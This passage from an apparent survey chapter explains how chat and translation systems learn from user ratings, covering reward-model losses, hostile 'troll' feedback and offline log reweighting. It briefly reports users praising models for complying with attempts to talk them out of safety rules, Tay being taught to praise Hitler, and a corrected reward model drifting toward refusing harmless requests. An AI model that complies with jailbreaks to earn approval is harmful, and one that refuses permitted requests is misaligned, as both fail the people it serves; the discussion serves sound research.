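Standardising replaces each score with its distance from that rater's average, divided by the spread of the rater's scores. A 4 from someone who usually gives 4s then counts as average. No equivalent correction exists for a choice between two translations.

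In the 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite the 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence against the common belief that comparisons are easier, but that conclusion is stronger than the data support. Without filtering, the two formats were equally reliable. Dropping disputed items favoured comparisons, and the students found comparisons slightly easier. Those two figures also depend on the chosen cut-offs and come from very few people. The study does show that five-point ratings can be as reliable as comparisons, which matters for a shop whose customers see one reply at a time.

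The five-point ratings were good enough to learn from, since reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on them raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1. Using pairwise choices instead gave 27.8. With a clean score for every translation it tried, the system would have reached 32.5.

Why did 800 rated translations help when eBay's 148,000 ratings did not? One likely reason is averaging. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $\rho$ of one:

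$$
\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}
$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.28, an average over 16 students has a reliability of about 0.86. eBay had about two ratings per title, which would give 0.44 even if its users were as careful as the students. The formula may also explain why dropping inconsistent students did not improve BLEU further. Averaging eight raters at 0.51 gives about 0.89, hardly better than sixteen at 0.28. Averaging removes only random error, so a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for the product photo, remains in the average.

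The figure of 800 translations understates the human effort, since several students judged each one. It also leaves out the other supervision. The system started from 5.9 million sentence pairs with human translations, and Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 machine translations, scored against human references, to the reward model's training data. The ratings improved a system that already depended on a great deal of human work, and the 2020 objection is about this dependence.

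### Thumbs and follow-up messages in chat

Thumbs ratings on BlenderBot 3 were more valid than star ratings on eBay. Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers per message whether the reply was good. The crowdworkers approved of 82.5% of replies with no feedback and 89.7% of those with a thumbs-up. For replies with a thumbs-down, approval was 38% when the user's reason was "off topic", 53% when it was "nonsensical" and 70.5% when it was "other". The average, weighted by how often users picked each reason, was about 49%.

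A thumbs-up raised the odds that a reply was good from about 5 to 1 to about 9 to 1, while a thumbs-down lowered them to even. The thumbs-down is more informative, but an operator who penalized every reply that received one would be wrong half the time, according to the crowdworkers' judgments. Those judgments are also imperfect, because the crowdworkers had to guess what the user wanted.

Follow-up messages are more common than thumbs, and the feedback in them is mostly critical. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 pieces of feedback in 223 conversations. Users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for missing information or confirmation 24 times, explained a mistake 18 times, pointed one out without explaining it 13 times, and praised the reply 9 times. Users have more reason to correct the assistant than to praise it, because only a correction can get them a better answer.

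Estimates of how often users give feedback vary a great deal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 34 WildChat conversations and counted feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The sample is small, and a few long conversations probably supply many of those late messages. The definition of feedback is also broad. A request to label the y-axis of a chart counts as dissatisfaction with the chart, though the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the chart.

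People can recognise this kind of feedback fairly reliably. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 in the 2024 study and 0.70 in Liu and colleagues' study. These figures measure agreement on whether a message is feedback, which is much easier to judge than whether the complaint is justified.

Language models do worse at the same task. In the 2024 study, a model flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 a person had found. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues left the five categories out of the instructions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before any reply. Liu and colleagues wrote better instructions, but on fully labelled conversations their model still found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

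Feedback can also be accurate for one user but a poor guide to what others want. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal requirement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to judge whether critical follow-ups should apply to all users with the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. On this estimate, about half of users' criticism is useful for personalisation but misleading as a general reward.

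### Does learning from chat feedback work?

In an early experiment, users' praise added little to the training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 78% of cases. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chats of any kind, and the praise added about three percentage points.

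Liu and colleagues tried to learn from the content of users' complaints. For each reply that had drawn criticism, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one that also used the complaint. They trained two small models on each set. Using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, a set of longer requests from real users, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

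The 2026 paper disputes the conclusion that the feedback is to blame. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 good answers to technical questions and made four faulty versions of each (2,000 in all), each with a different kind of error, such as a reversed condition in code. They asked two models to improve each faulty version, with and without a simulated user's comment. They knew which error they had planted, so they could check whether the model repaired it. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%.

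They also varied how much the comment contained, on a smaller set of answers.

| Comment available to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare thumbs-down corresponds roughly to the second row and a detailed correction to the last. For both models, the full correction helped about three times as much as the bare complaint.

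The benefit often disappeared when a language model compared the two revisions. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Judges tended to miss errors that a model of similar strength had failed to find on its own, and they favored changes of style. Liu and colleagues used a reward model and GPT-4 as judges, so their experiments could have missed real gains for the same reason.

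This evidence is persuasive for the planted errors but weaker for real users. In the real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, but a revision counted as a success if it dealt with the user's comment, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the comment. The automatic check also agreed poorly with a human annotator on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they only revised individual answers and did not train a model.

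### Hostile feedback

Some users give false signals because they want to break the system, a case not considered so far. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix to measure the damage. A classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated "helpers", who label correctly, and "trolls", who mislabel messages. The classifier's error rate was 4% with helpers only and 31% when half the users were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels.

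Their best defence looks at each user's whole record:

1. Split the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat for every part.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and discard all data from users who disagree too often.
3. For the remaining users, discard the individual labels that disagree.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

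This cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Judging each label separately, without looking at who gave it, only reached 19%.

A user's record is more informative than a single label. Suppose the classifier in step 1 is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its predictions will differ from 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a troll's, so one mismatch is weak evidence of trolling. Over ten labels, however, about 94% of trolls but only 3% of helpers would have five or more mismatches. This defence needs those ten labels, and most of BlenderBot 3's users never gave a thumbs up or down.

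It also fails against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages and label them all safe. Against these users, the defence raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, and discarding whole users without the third step raised it to 38%. This is probably because most of the unsafe examples in the data carry the wrong label, so the classifier learns from the trolls' labels and its predictions start to contradict the helpers' labels.

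Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages in one sample from real BlenderBot 3 users to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In the follow-up study, Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. In ordinary conversations, a thumbs-up doubled the odds that crowdworkers would call a reply good, but in adversarial ones it raised them by only about 30%.

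Xu and colleagues responded by adding labels from crowdworkers, who were paid to judge which feedback to trust. They combined these labels with the users' feedback in a reward model and used it to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

More recent chat logs contain a less obvious form of the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a public site for comparing models, many of these requests were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Like gaslight trolls, these users supply harmful material together with approval. But their praise is sincere, so a filter that looks for dishonest ratings should leave it in.

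## How is user feedback turned into a reward model?

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added part that outputs a number instead of text. Developers run it on logged replies and adjust its parameters to reduce a *loss*, which measures how poorly its numbers match the feedback users gave. The loss depends on the type of feedback in the log, and each loss is based on an assumption about how users behave.

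### Hearts and silence

Many products record only whether a reply received a positive signal, such as a heart. Let $z$ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The reward model outputs a probability $p_\theta(x,y)$ that the reply will receive the signal. Its loss over $N$ logged replies is the binary cross-entropy:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_i \log p_\theta(x_i,y_i) + (1-z_i)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]
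$$

If the model predicts a heart with 90% probability, the loss for that reply is 0.11 when the heart arrives and 2.30 when it doesn't. Over many replies, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the actual rates. Each customer only has to react to one reply, so this loss works with bandit feedback. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that products routinely collect likes and clicks on single replies, while comparisons require users to read several.

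The loss treats a response with no feedback as a 0, which is correct for predicting hearts but not for judging quality. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a positive signal as the product of the user's approval and the user's inclination to act on it. For example, people often copy a useful fact but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

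Suppose 60% of a shop's customers like a reply that contains a tracking number, and a third of those copy it, while 90% like a well-worded apology, and 2% of those copy it. Then 20% of all customers copy the tracking number and 1.8% copy the apology. A reward model trained on copying would rate the tracking number about eleven times as highly as the apology, although more customers like the apology. More data would make the estimated copy rates more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

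Wang and colleagues train two models together. One estimates the probability $q$ that the customer approved, and the other the probability $a$ that the customer would act on approval. For a reply that nobody copied, the chance that the customer liked it anyway is

$$
P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{q(1-a)}{1-qa}
$$

For the tracking number, this probability drops from 0.60 to 0.50, so not being copied counts somewhat against it. For the apology, it stays at 0.90, because almost nobody copies an apology. Training then uses these probabilities as labels instead of the zeros.

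The researchers tested this on public datasets of rated replies, removing some labels to imitate users who give no feedback. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained a 0.52 share of the variation in the true labels ($R^2$), up from 0.15 with the ordinary loss. On HelpSteer, the share rose from 0.12 to 0.31. The advantage shrank as a larger share of satisfied users reacted.

However, a log of copies gives only the product of $q$ and $a$. A 20% copy rate could equally come from 60% approval and a one-third chance of copying, or from one-third approval and a 60% chance of copying. The two models' losses are also symmetric, so swapping the models would leave the total loss unchanged. Wang and colleagues' proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. Their experiments also built both estimators on an existing reward model, so they did not start from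 user signals alone.

A survey avoids part of this problem because users can answer "no". *USM* (2024) describes a recommender system that puts survey questions in users' feeds. The log records who answered and what they answered, so the developers could train a separate model of who answers and use it to correct their predictions.

### When one reply in a thousand gets a heart

Meta's chatbot receives roughly one heart per thousand messages. At that rate, the log contains 999 replies without a heart for every reply with one. Developers can save computation by randomly discarding most of the replies without hearts. If they keep one in 111 of them, 9 remain for each reply with a heart, and replies with hearts make up one training example in ten.

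This makes hearts look far more common than they are. The odds of a heart, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no heart, are now 111 times too high for every type of reply. To undo this, developers subtract the logarithm of 111, which is 4.71, from the model's log-odds:

$$
\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{1-p_{\text{model}}} - 4.71
$$

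| Model's prediction | True rate of hearts |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.89% |
| 85% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The correction doesn't affect the choice of the best among several replies to the same customer, because it never changes their order, and it doesn't affect measures that depend only on order. *WildReward*, for example, discarded many negative examples from a test set and then measured how often a well-received reply scored above a badly received one. The proportion of negative examples in the test set doesn't affect that figure.

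Correcting the predicted probabilities does matter when the shop wants to forecast how many hearts a new version will receive, or weigh hearts against another reward. It can also change which version looks better on average. Suppose two questions are equally common. Before correction, version 1's replies both have a predicted heart rate of 50%, while version 2's have rates of 10% and 85%. The uncorrected averages favour version 1 by 50% to 47.5%, but the corrected averages favour version 2 by 2.5% to 0.9%. Reinforcement learning maximises an average, so a developer who wants more hearts should correct the probabilities before using them as rewards.

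### Graded ratings

A star rating contains more information than a heart. The simplest way to use it is regression, which trains the model to predict the number of stars $s$ by minimising the squared error, $(r_\theta(x,y)-s)^2$. This assumes that the step from one star to two is worth as much as the step from four to five. The model also learns to predict the average rating, so a reply that half of users give one star and half give five gets the same score as one that everyone gives three.

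*Ordinal regression* uses only the order of the grades during training. The WildReward team used four grades, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and turned each grade $g$ into three yes-or-no questions: is it above 1, above 2, above 3? The loss for one reply adds up the cross-entropy for each question:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinal}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(g>k)\log P_\theta(g>k) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(g>k)\big)\log\big(1-P_\theta(g>k)\big)\Big]
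$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(g>k)$ is 1 if the grade is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The reply's score is the expected grade, which is 1 plus the three probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. This score again relies on the assumption of equal steps, because moving up any one grade adds one point.

Both losses also assume that generous and strict customers mean the same thing by the same grade.

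### Two replies to compare

The usual loss for paid comparisons comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}})
$$

If reply B scores one point more than reply A, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose B. Adding 100 points to the score of every reply to one question would not change these probabilities. The scores therefore show which reply to a refund question is best, but not whether the shop answers refund questions better than delivery questions.

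Some disagreement between people helps measure the reward gap. If 73% choose B, the gap must be one point, but if everybody chooses B, the data only show that the gap is large.

This loss can't be used with bandit feedback because each customer sees only one reply. The shop could pair customers who asked the same question and received different replies, but a difference in their reactions might come from the customers rather than the replies.

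The Bradley–Terry model can also lead to wrong interpretations of comparisons between unfinished conversations. Researchers applying it to clips of behaviour usually score each clip by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers a clip's total reward, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash.

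Knox and colleagues score each clip by its *regret*, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best available ones. In a simple grid-world experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. The difference could also matter if annotators compared half-finished support chats, because an immediate promise of a refund looks good until the order turns out to be non-refundable. If annotators compare complete replies to the same message and treat each reply as the end of the task, regret and total reward predict the same choices.

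### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Developers trained reward models on user feedback before large language models existed. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained one for a telephone service that gave information about restaurants in Cambridge. The system earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point per turn, whether or not the call succeeded. It could check for success by asking callers whether they had found everything they were looking for. To avoid bothering callers, it asked only when the reward model's prediction of success was uncertain.

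The reward model was a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outcomes and is less certain about inputs unlike any it has seen. It worked in four steps:

1. A neural network summarised the finished call as a list of 64 numbers, $d$.
2. The Gaussian process compared $d$ with each earlier call $d'$ through the similarity function $p^2 \exp(-\lVert d-d'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where $p$ and $\ell$ are adjustable. An added noise term allowed for careless ratings.
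3. From the outcomes of similar calls, it estimated a hidden success score with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The probability of success was $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{1+v}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. If this probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller and added the answer to its data. Otherwise it used the prediction as the reward.

Suppose $m$ is 1.5. If the system has handled many similar calls and $v$ is 0.2, the probability is 91% and the system doesn't ask. If the call is unusual and $v$ is 3, the probability falls to 77% and the system asks. During the first 50 calls, the limits were wider, so it asked more often.

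Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each, or 2,550 in total. The system needed a rating for 454 of them, so it could skip the question on the other 82%. Between calls 500 and 850, callers rated 90.9% of its calls as successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that learned from every rating. The researchers credit the noise term, which allows for the careless answers callers often gave.

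Nearly all of the reward model's mistakes were failed calls scored as successes. Among the calls it scored without asking the caller, callers considered 204 to be failures, but the model identified only 52% of these, so about 98 failed calls earned the reward for success. Su and colleagues attribute this to the small number of failures in the training data. As the policy improved, the reward model had fewer examples of failure to learn from.

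Besides ratings, the method also needed earlier conversations to train the network in step 1, which learned from 8,565 of them with paid crowdworkers. The callers in the experiment were paid too.

### Labels from follow-up messages

WildReward built a reward model from WildChat without human comparisons. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% contained no clear judgement of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

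To build a training set, they then had the same language model sort follow-ups into five grades of satisfaction, with unclear messages in the middle. If a user praised one reply, the team also counted nearby replies on the same topic as good, which added 12,310 positive examples. This rule had held for 90% of the 20 examples they checked. They corrected 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal, and removed the remaining unclear cases. This left about 186,000 labelled replies, on which they trained two models with the ordinal loss.

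The 12,310 added examples increased the number of positives by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positives in the final data. Criticism outnumbered praise by 17 to 1 in the sample of messages, but apparently by only 2 or 3 to 1 in the training set. Most of the extra positives must come from interpretation, such as treating an interested follow-up question as approval, or from the language model's own ratings of replies in unclear cases.

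On the hard version of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the larger reward model picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, another test of picking the better answer, the larger model scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight conventional models. With the same amount of training data, results were better when the data came from ten times as many users.

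The team also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. For each of 20,000 prompts, the chat model wrote eight replies, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The chat model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with a conventional reward model. When the team collected the replies before training rather than during it, the average reached only 58.6, possibly because the chat model changed as it trained and the fixed replies became less like its own.

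### Making a second reply

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes two ways to build pairs of replies when users have only seen one. Both use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score replaced by how much more likely the policy makes a reply than the reference policy does:

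$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,u)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,u)}\right)
$$

Here $y^+$ is the better reply, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The symbol $u$ is a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model writes from the user's past conversations.

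In *user-guided rewrites*, a language model revises a reply using the user's next message. If a customer replies, "You didn't say when," the model adds a date. The revision becomes $y^+$ and the original becomes $y^-$. GPT-4o classified about 27% of all user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts that contained this kind of feedback.

*User-based rewards* also cover requests that received no feedback. The chat model writes 64 replies, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them given the description of the user. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair.

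The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. OpenAI's o3 judged the replies using information about what each user liked.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's replies |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9% |
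| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came without user-specific information. Rewriting without feedback gained 13.8 points, and the feedback added another 5.7. Scoring replies without the user's history gained 15.4 points, and the history added another 3.4. In a human study with ten participants, people preferred the trained models to the original Llama model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

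To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama write new assistant replies. A complaint in the training data therefore follows a Llama reply that the user never saw, which may weaken the connection between the complaint and the fault. A company that trained on its own logs would not have this problem.

The researchers also trained a model on simulated user complaints about math solutions, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Its average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the simulated complaints were based on incorrect steps that paid annotators had already marked.

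### Language models as interpreters

Both projects began with real users' messages, but other language models did much of the judging.

| Task | *WildReward* | *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting users' messages | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
| Writing the better reply | Not needed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Scoring replies for training | The new reward model | Athene-RM-8B |
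| Judging the trained model | GPT-4o mini, on two of six benchmarks | o3 and GPT-4 Turbo |

These models are themselves a source of supervision. Athene-RM-8B, for instance, learned from preference pairs, which user feedback was supposed to replace. The rewriting experiments also used it to remove revisions that scored below the original. This filtering raised the gain on the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4. The 2020 objection therefore still applies, although using an existing model costs a developer far less than paying its own annotators. The developer also adopts that model's standard for a good reply.

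*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes doing without a separate interpreter. The model being trained reads the user's follow-up, $o$, and calculates how this changes the probability of each token $y_i$ it wrote earlier:

$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, o)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}
$$

Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, receives a full sentence, and objects. If adding the objection to the context lowers the model's probability for the first unwanted word from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal for that word is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, and training makes the word less likely. Scoring each word is more precise than giving the whole reply one score, but it only works if the model can already interpret the complaint.

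Another option is to train a model to imitate the user's judgement. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users on real logs and had them rate each reply during the conversation. These ratings matched a separate judge model as a source of rewards and cut the computation for reinforcement learning by more than half. However, matching another language model is weaker evidence than matching users.

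### Does a reward model remove noise?

A reward model learns from many people at once, so one might expect their mistakes to cancel out. Whether they do depends on who makes mistakes about which replies. Let $q$ be the share of customers who would approve of a reply if they judged it carefully. Let $\mu$ be the chance that approval gets recorded as disapproval, and $\nu$ the chance of the opposite error. The recorded approval rate is then

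$$
P(z=1) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,q + \nu
$$

Suppose 70% of customers would approve of a correct refusal on reflection, and 40% would approve of an evasive answer. If both error rates, $\mu$ and $\nu$, are 20% for both replies, the recorded approval rates are 62% and 44%. The gap is smaller, but the refusal still ranks higher. Now suppose that refusals annoy people, so that $\mu$ rises to 70% and $\nu$ falls to 10% for the refusal. Its recorded approval rate drops to 24%, below the evasive answer's 44%. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score the evasive answer higher, and collecting more of them would not correct this.

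*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels in a training set were random, but remained far above chance.

The 572 complaints about justified refusals made up only 0.3% of WildReward's labels, but they all wrongly penalised refusing. Without correction, the smaller reward model preferred the refusal in only 28.5% of test cases where refusing was right. Correcting the labels raised this to 90.4%, but it also introduced a smaller bias towards refusing. When the request was harmless, the model preferred the helpful answer in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%.

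The log alone generally can't reveal these error rates. A reply with 24% recorded approval could be a good refusal that annoyed people or simply a bad answer. Pan and colleagues therefore add a small set of reliable labels, such as experts' judgements. They train a model to estimate $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each reply, and adjust it until the corrected user labels resemble the reliable labels on similar replies. The correction replaces each label $z$ with

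$$
\hat{z} = \frac{z-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}
$$

For the refusal, approval becomes 4.5 and disapproval becomes −0.5. With 24% approval, the average is the true rate, 0.70. But a single approving customer now has a large effect on the average, so removing the bias makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. The reward model's final loss applies the same correction to the cross-entropy.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with artificial errors that varied from reply to reply. On HelpSteer, $R^2$ was −0.19 with the ordinary loss, which is worse than always predicting the average, and 0.34 with their correction. The best method without reliable labels reached 0.29, so most of the improvement did not require them. However, the artificial errors matched the kind of noise the method assumes, and real users' errors may not.

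The experiments set aside 5% of the training data as reliable labels. For a shop with 100,000 rated replies, that would mean 5,000 expert judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues objected to this kind of additional supervision, but it requires far fewer judgements than labelling the whole log.

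## How can a system learn from its logs without experimenting on users?

Kreutzer and colleagues consider it too risky for an assistant like the shop's to learn live, with an update after every thumb or heart. Some feedback is hostile or unrepresentative, and misinterpreting it can make the assistant worse while customers are using it. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down within 24 hours in 2016 after users taught it to praise Hitler. Developers usually store the feedback in the interaction log instead and train the next version *offline*, so that they can test it before customers use it.

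But the log contains only the replies that the old version gave. In the refund example, it gave the general reply A, the specific reply B and the hand-off C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Approval was 20% for A, 80% for B and 30% for C, or 40% overall. The developers want to know what approval rate they would get from a new version they are considering, which would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

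### Reweighting the log

The standard correction is *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS). A reply's propensity is the probability with which the logging policy gave it. IPS multiplies each logged reward by the new version's probability for the reply and divides it by the old version's. With 1,000 logged replies, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | Times logged | Approvals | Weight (new ÷ old) | Weighted approvals |
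| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 100 | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40 | 40 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33 | 560 |
| C | 200 | 60 | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.50 | 30 |

The weighted approvals add up to 630, so the estimate for the new version is 0.63, although no customer has used it. In symbols, with $\pi_0$ for the logging policy and $n$ logged replies,

$$
\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x_t)}
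$$

To see why this works, take one input and average the weighted reward over the replies the old version would give:

$$
\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)
$$

The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the expected reward of the new version. Developers can also train with the same formula by adjusting $\pi$ to raise the estimate.

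The cancellation works only if the old version had some chance of giving every reply the new one might give. Very small chances also make the estimate unreliable. If the old version gave a reply 1% of the time and the new one would give it 50% of the time, each rating of that reply counts fifty times, so one careless rating can change the estimate a lot. Long replies make this worse because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the new version, the reply's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131.

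### When the log contains only the most likely reply

Many production systems always show their single most likely output, to spare users the inferior ones. This is *deterministic logging*. The shop's log would then contain reply A 1,000 times with a propensity of 1, and IPS would reduce to

$$
\hat{V}_{\text{DPM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\pi(y_t \mid x_t)
$$

Deterministic propensity matching (DPM) gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the new version, while the true value is still 0.63. The log has no evidence about reply B, which accounts for most of the new version's success.

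Without some further assumption, no method can recover the reward of a reply that never appears in the log. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) proved in *Exploration Scavenging* that a log can be useless even if every reply appears in it half the time. Suppose half of the shop's customers ask about refunds and half about deliveries. The old version always sends a form to the first group and a tracking link to the second. A new version would do the reverse. The table shows two possible worlds, where 1 means approval.

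| Question and reply | In the log? | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund, form | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Refund, link | No | 0 | 1 |
| Delivery, form | No | 0 | 1 |
| Delivery, link | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The old version produces the same log in both worlds, even though the new version would please nobody in world 1 and everybody in world 2. Langford and colleagues also proved that a log is sufficient if the system's choice of actions doesn't depend on the input and it uses each action often enough, even if it never picks at random. The shop can't use this result, because its assistant has to base its answers on customers' questions.

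The main theorems in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) are positive, although Kreutzer and colleagues cite the paper for another impossibility result. If a system always showed one advert on Monday and another on Tuesday, its log resembles that of a system that chose between them at random. Changing versions can therefore supply the variety that each version lacks, as long as the mix of users and requests stays the same. The method underrates choices that are rare in the log, so it can miss a very good one. Strehl and colleagues also say that no estimator works in general if the old system also adapted to its own history.

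On about a month of data from an advertising company, the method estimated a click rate of 1.32% for the trained policy and 1.11% for a random choice among adverts that had already appeared on the page. A simpler policy predicted the click rate of every advert, including those never shown on the page, and picked the advert with the highest prediction. Its estimated click rate was zero, and its choices were implausible.

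Long replies almost never repeat exactly, as adverts do, but different replies share words. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, conjectured that varied inputs can therefore take the place of varied outputs. A translation system that always shows its best guess still uses the same word in many sentences, and the ratings can show where the word fits. This assumes that what makes a word good in one sentence carries over to similar sentences, but in the two worlds above, nothing carries over from refund questions to delivery questions. Varied inputs are also only a partial substitute, because phrases the system never uses get no ratings.

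Simulations in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) support the conjecture. A German–English system translated TED talks, a kind of text it had not trained on, and each translation received a reward computed from a human reference. The system started at 22.76 BLEU. Training on a log of its most likely translations raised this to 24.78, and training on a log of randomly sampled translations raised it to 24.85. Deterministic logging worked almost as well as random sampling here, though the rewards were far cleaner than users' ratings.

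### Degenerate solutions and their repairs

Training on even a varied log can produce a bad policy. Lawrence and colleagues prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy can maximise the DPM or IPS estimate by giving a probability of 1 to every logged reply with a positive reward. Even a reply rated 0.1 adds a little to the total, so training reinforces it. And because no reward is negative, training ignores replies rated 0 when it should discourage them.

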